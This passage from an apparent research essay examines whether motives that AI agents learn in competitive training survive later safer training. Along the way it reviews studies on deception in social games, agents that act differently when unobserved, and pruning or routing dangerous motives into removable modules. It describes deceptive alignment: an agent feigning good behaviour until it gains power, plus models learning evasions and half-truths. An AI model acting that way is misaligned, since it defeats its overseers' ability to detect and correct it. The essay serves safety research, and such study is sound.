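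An older experiment did involve agents. In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (2022), Yao, Yu and colleagues had two networks cooperate. One described a picture in invented symbols, and the other tried to pick out the picture from the description. The researchers then trained a new language model on 2 million tokens of these messages, followed by 2 million tokens of human language. Across ten languages, its perplexity was on average 24.6% lower than that of a model trained on the human language alone. The benefit shrank with more human data. In a related image-captioning test, training on the messages raised a quality score from 30.8 to 35.7 with a small training set, but only from 117.5 to 118.1 with the full one.

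Learning from the messages also worked significantly better than reusing the network that wrote them. If the same were true of competitive worlds, a developer could record what the agents did, train a new system on the record and discard the agents. The new system would never have competed for anything, though it could still learn bad behavior from the record.

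## Would dangerous motives survive the move to safer training?

Ngo's second hypothesis is that the agent later loses the motives it learned in competition. Starting with competition makes sense only if this is true, and Ngo himself made one of the best arguments against it in *Multi-agent safety*.

### The obedient CEO

Suppose that agents compete in a simulated world for a very long time, and that amassing resources helps them in almost every situation. Developers then fine-tune one of them to run a company, a job in which it shouldn't hoard anything for itself. The agent could drop the goal of amassing resources, or it could keep the goal and realise that the best way to achieve it is to behave like a good CEO until it has more power. Ngo thought the second outcome more likely because it takes only one extra inference, whereas the first requires a little late training to undo a goal that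 earlier training reinforced repeatedly. He compared such goals to people's basic biological drives, which are also hard to change. The argument applies best to motives that are useful nearly everywhere, such as gathering resources and building coalitions, which competition is likely to teach. An agent that hid its goal in this way would be an example of the deceptive alignment that worried Kokotajlo.

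Punishing bad behaviour during the competition is difficult because it is unclear what counts as bad behaviour in a simulation. Taking another agent's virtual food harms nobody. Ngo suggested teaching obedience instead. People would give the agents instructions inside the simulated world, with large rewards for obeying and penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want, so that obedience is the only habit that reliably earns rewards. For example, an agent that hoards food might be told to give it away.

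A reader replied that this could fail in the same way as the CEO's training. An agent that already cares about survival and resources could learn that obeying people helps it survive and get resources. Another reader imagined agents that obey because they know they will die if they don't, and that stop obeying once they are out of the simulation. The same reader pointed out that if agents obeyed any voice from the sky, their rivals would climb trees and shout "bring food", so the agents would learn to distrust any instruction that didn't exactly match the format they were used to.

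Ngo agreed that the concern was real. His main reply was that he hoped starting a new task 20% of the way through training would be very different from starting it 99% of the way through. Even 99% probably understates how late people took up modern work, since 10,000 years of civilisation is only about 0.005% of the roughly 200 million years since the first mammals. He added that instructions can push directly against an agent's existing motives, which is much harder to do with the job of a CEO.

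### When to switch

A gradated curriculum also depends on switching to safer training early enough, but an early switch gives up some of the savings. In the favourable case of the earlier worked example, the developer switches after 20 units. The table adds other switching points, assuming the work within each phase is spread evenly.

| Dangerous units before switching | Safe units afterwards | Total, including 5 for switching | Tax | Safe share of training |
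|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 51 | 70 | 56% | 73% |
| 20 | 30 | 55 | 22% | 55% |
| 32.5 | 15 | 52.5 | 17% | 29% |
| 42.5 | 3 | 50.5 | 12% | 6% |

The first row is Ngo's 20%, and its tax is far higher than the tax from waiting until the start is over. Waiting longer than that lowers the tax by at most another 10 percentage points, while reducing safe training to almost nothing. So if the first hypothesis is right, the developer should switch as soon as the hard part of the start is finished.

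Dangerous motives may already be present by the time an agent moves to safer training. Sourbut noted that natural selection produced simple attractions and aversions long before flexible planning. An animal that could predict exactly how a predator would pounce, but had no inclination to avoid it, would be unlikely to survive and reproduce. He thought that selecting artificial agents for resources and influence would similarly ingrain self-interested motives early. He was unsure whether an agent's later planning would absorb these motives or leave them in a separate part of the network. He tended to think that older learning is harder to remove because other abilities come to depend on it, although long training might also make it simpler and easier to edit.

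Sourbut concluded that a gradated curriculum cannot keep early motives from reaching the finished system unless developers can prevent them, find and remove them, or train them away. Preventing them would mean changing the competition, which is the part of the curriculum that is supposed to produce intelligence efficiently.

### What competition teaches language models

Recent experiments give some idea of what safer training would have to remove. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models, each with about 8 billion parameters, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and 20 simulated people chose between pairs of messages. The researchers then trained each model on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the simulated people's reasons for their choices.

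Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. The largest relative increase was in one model's social media posts, where false information rose by 189%, but only from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. In the other model's posts, it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The overall effect is mild, and an agent could write a misleading advert without having any lasting goal.

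In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to Ngo's competitive regime by training models on three games with secret roles. In Werewolves, two players secretly kill the others at night, and by day everyone argues about whom to execute. A model with 4 billion parameters first learned to imitate winning players, then learned from a reward based on whether its side won. They also tested it on three games it had not been trained on.

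| Behaviour of the hidden players | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 steps of rewards | After 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing someone they know is innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Stating something they know is false | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |

The model learned to make accusations that nobody could disprove from the record of the game, and to avoid disprovable lies. A similar change appeared outside the games, in a test where an AI assistant has a reason to hide bad news. Between the imitation stage and the end of training, outright lies fell from 47% of conversations to 31%, but evasions and half-truths rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful conversations hardly changed. This is worrying because it suggests that habits from competition may not stay in the simulation, and because evasions are harder to catch than lies.

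However, the model's skill at deceiving may not be very general. After 180 steps of rewards, hidden players won 74% of their games against the opponent they had trained with, up from 52%. Against an unfamiliar opponent, they won 37.5% both before and after. Competition was the last stage of training in both this experiment and El and Zou's, so neither shows how easily a developer could undo the effects with safer training.

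### Does early training last?

Other researchers have varied the order of training, although with text instead of competition. Tice and colleagues trained a model on data that included about 1% documents in which AI systems behave badly. Before post-training, it chose the misaligned action 51% of the time on questions related to those documents, compared with 45% for a model trained without them. Both models then received the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, the model trained on the bad documents chose the misaligned action less often than the other one. The researchers suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. But when they added bad documents only towards the end of base training, they found lasting increases in misalignment.

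That is encouraging for Ngo's order, which puts the worst influences first. But good influences survived post-training too. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without extra documents. The bigger difference from Ngo's case is that a competitive agent would be rewarded for seeking power, while these models only read about AI systems doing so.

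Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing more directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of text and introduced safety material, such as refusals and explanations of why something is harmful, at the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or not at all. With ordinary text generation, the base models that got the material after 20% or 60% were the safest, and those that never got it were the least safe. Starting at 20% also preserved safety well through further training on mathematics. So safety training may not need to start at the beginning, but the early phase in this study contained only safe text, so it gave the model nothing dangerous to unlearn.

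Other results also make late correction look harder. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that behaviours from pretraining are harder to remove with post-training than the reverse. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) studies language-model agents trained first to be safe and then to be helpful, and finds that they kept most of the gain from safety training. To use invented scores, if helpfulness training alone gives a safety score of 40 and safety training alone gives 80, an agent that scores 70 after both has kept three quarters of the gain. That persistence is good news for safety training, but it also suggests that a habit can survive later training that isn't aimed at it. Training an agent to answer chemistry questions might likewise do little to discourage hoarding.

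*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) adds that such a habit may not be visible. After fine-tuning, models that had read safety text in a small final part of pretraining refused no more requests than models that had not. But when the researchers trained both further, the models that had read the safety text kept many more of their refusals. The effect occurred only when the safety text came last, and it weakened as that text made up a smaller share of pretraining, which again suggests that late material has a large influence. A developer who tested both models after fine-tuning would have had no reason to expect this difference. Similarly, an agent that has just moved to question answering might pass every test and still respond differently to the next stage of training because of what it learned in competition.

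Even when late training does change behaviour, it may leave the underlying ability in place. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a small language model, GPT-2 medium, to prefer inoffensive text. The model became less toxic, but they found that the parts that produced toxic text were still there and the model had learned to bypass them. A simple change to the network made it toxic again.

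### Removing the motive

Ngo proposed removing the part of the network responsible for goal-directed thought before starting the next training regime. The agent would then have to develop new motives, and he hoped the safer regimes would reward only limited ones. Finding the right part seemed to require much less understanding than reading the agent's thoughts. He believed neuroscientists already know roughly which parts of the human brain are most responsible for motivation, even though they can't read a person's plans from a brain scan. He asked for corrections on this point because he didn't know much neuroscience.

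In October 2021, Ngo developed the idea further and called it module pruning. A module is a group of artificial neurons with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest. If developers found that a module was responsible for aggression or deception, they could set its weights to zero. This would probably damage useful abilities too, so they would then continue training, hoping the network would recover those abilities without fully rebuilding the module. He thought the method might suit agents from competitive environments particularly well.

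Removing parts of a network to eliminate dangerous motives works only if trained networks have modules and each module has a recognisable job. Ngo cited Filan and colleagues, who had found that simple networks were surprisingly modular in their connections. It was less clear whether each module had a distinct function. In 2020, Olah and colleagues had found small circuits with understandable functions, but also individual neurons that responded to several unrelated things. Removing one of those neurons would remove more than the developer intended. Ngo also relied on evidence from brain injuries, but some readers objected that artificial networks might not resemble brains closely enough for this to be informative.

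Later work has found a problem with the second step, continuing to train. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) cite a study in which language models quickly relearned concepts that researchers had pruned from them. They suggest that finding exactly the right part of a network after training may be very hard. This matters for a curriculum because the agent has three more regimes to go through. If a little of the motive remains and still helps the agent win games in the second regime, training could strengthen it again.

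Ngo also raised the "counterintuitive possibility" that developers could deliberately train an agent to misbehave in limited ways, so that it forms a distinct module they can remove. Sourbut found this disconcerting but possibly useful. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested something similar with offensive language. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on clean web text mixed with posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content, which made up as much as a quarter of the data. Adding more of these posts made the models more toxic, but they also represented toxicity more clearly internally. The researchers could then steer the models away from toxicity more precisely by adjusting the activity of 30 small components as the models wrote. With steering, adding toxic data made the output less toxic, up to a point.

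This supports the idea that a bad trait is easier to control when a network has learned it well. But the researchers suppressed the trait each time the model ran, without deleting anything. People can also usually tell whether a sentence is offensive by reading it, whereas the good CEO and the patient hoarder may write the same memo.

### Deciding in advance where it goes

If modules are hard to find in a trained network, developers can try to create them during training. In ordinary training, every example can change weights throughout the network. Gradient routing, introduced by Cloud and colleagues, blocks some of these changes. The developer labels certain examples, such as texts about viruses, and lets them change only, or mainly, a chosen part of the network. Deleting that part after training removes most of what the network learned from those examples.

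The method also works on some unlabelled examples. Once the chosen part is good at predicting texts about viruses, it helps predict the unlabelled ones too, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn about viruses. In a model with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed only 20 words and word fragments related to virology, deleted the chosen part and briefly retrained the model. Its predictions of biology texts got worse, even when the score excluded those 20 items.

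In one of their experiments, an agent moved around a grid of 25 squares, one containing a diamond and another a ghost. The researchers wanted it to go to the diamond, but they could check which of the two it had reached only some of the time, and the agent could see when they were able to check. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost when they could check and to go to a nearby ghost when they couldn't, which is a very small version of the CEO problem. The researchers then gave the network one part for each destination and used the checked episodes to make sure that what it learned about reaching each destination went into the matching part. With only the diamond part switched on, the agent mostly did what they wanted. When they could check 5% of the time, it did about as well as agents trained with the other methods did with six times as much checking.

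Of these experiments, this one comes closest to removing a motive. But the two goals were separate squares on a grid, and the researchers knew before training which one they didn't want. They also point out that the method works only if the agent behaves coherently after they switch off one part, which won't be true in general.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to larger language models in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds a small group of extra neurons to each layer for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on biology, for example, training updates the biology neurons more often than the general ones, which the researchers sometimes freeze entirely. In a model with 800 million parameters, they isolated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a subject's neurons worked nearly as well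 as never training on the subject, and retraining the model on harmful material did not easily bring the knowledge back. A method that tried to erase knowledge from a finished model only suppressed it, but similar retraining restored most of it.

The results held in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and larger models showed a larger gap between what they kept and what they lost. When half of the data had no labels, GRAM isolated knowledge better than leaving out the labelled texts did. GRAM therefore avoids two of the problems with module pruning, because developers know where the module is and the knowledge does not quickly return.

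But virology is much easier to label than a motive. Developers can tell whether a text is about viruses, and most of what a model learns from other texts is unrelated to them. In a competition for food, nearly every episode rewards planning ahead and acquiring resources, including the episodes that teach the skills developers want. Developers could label an episode in which one agent cheats another, but an agent that cooperates to gain power later would look like one that simply cooperates. If they routed all long-term planning into one module, deleting it might make the system safe but also remove much of the intelligence that the competition was meant to produce. Roland and colleagues have also not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, and Ngo's agent would need to learn three new kinds of task after losing its module.
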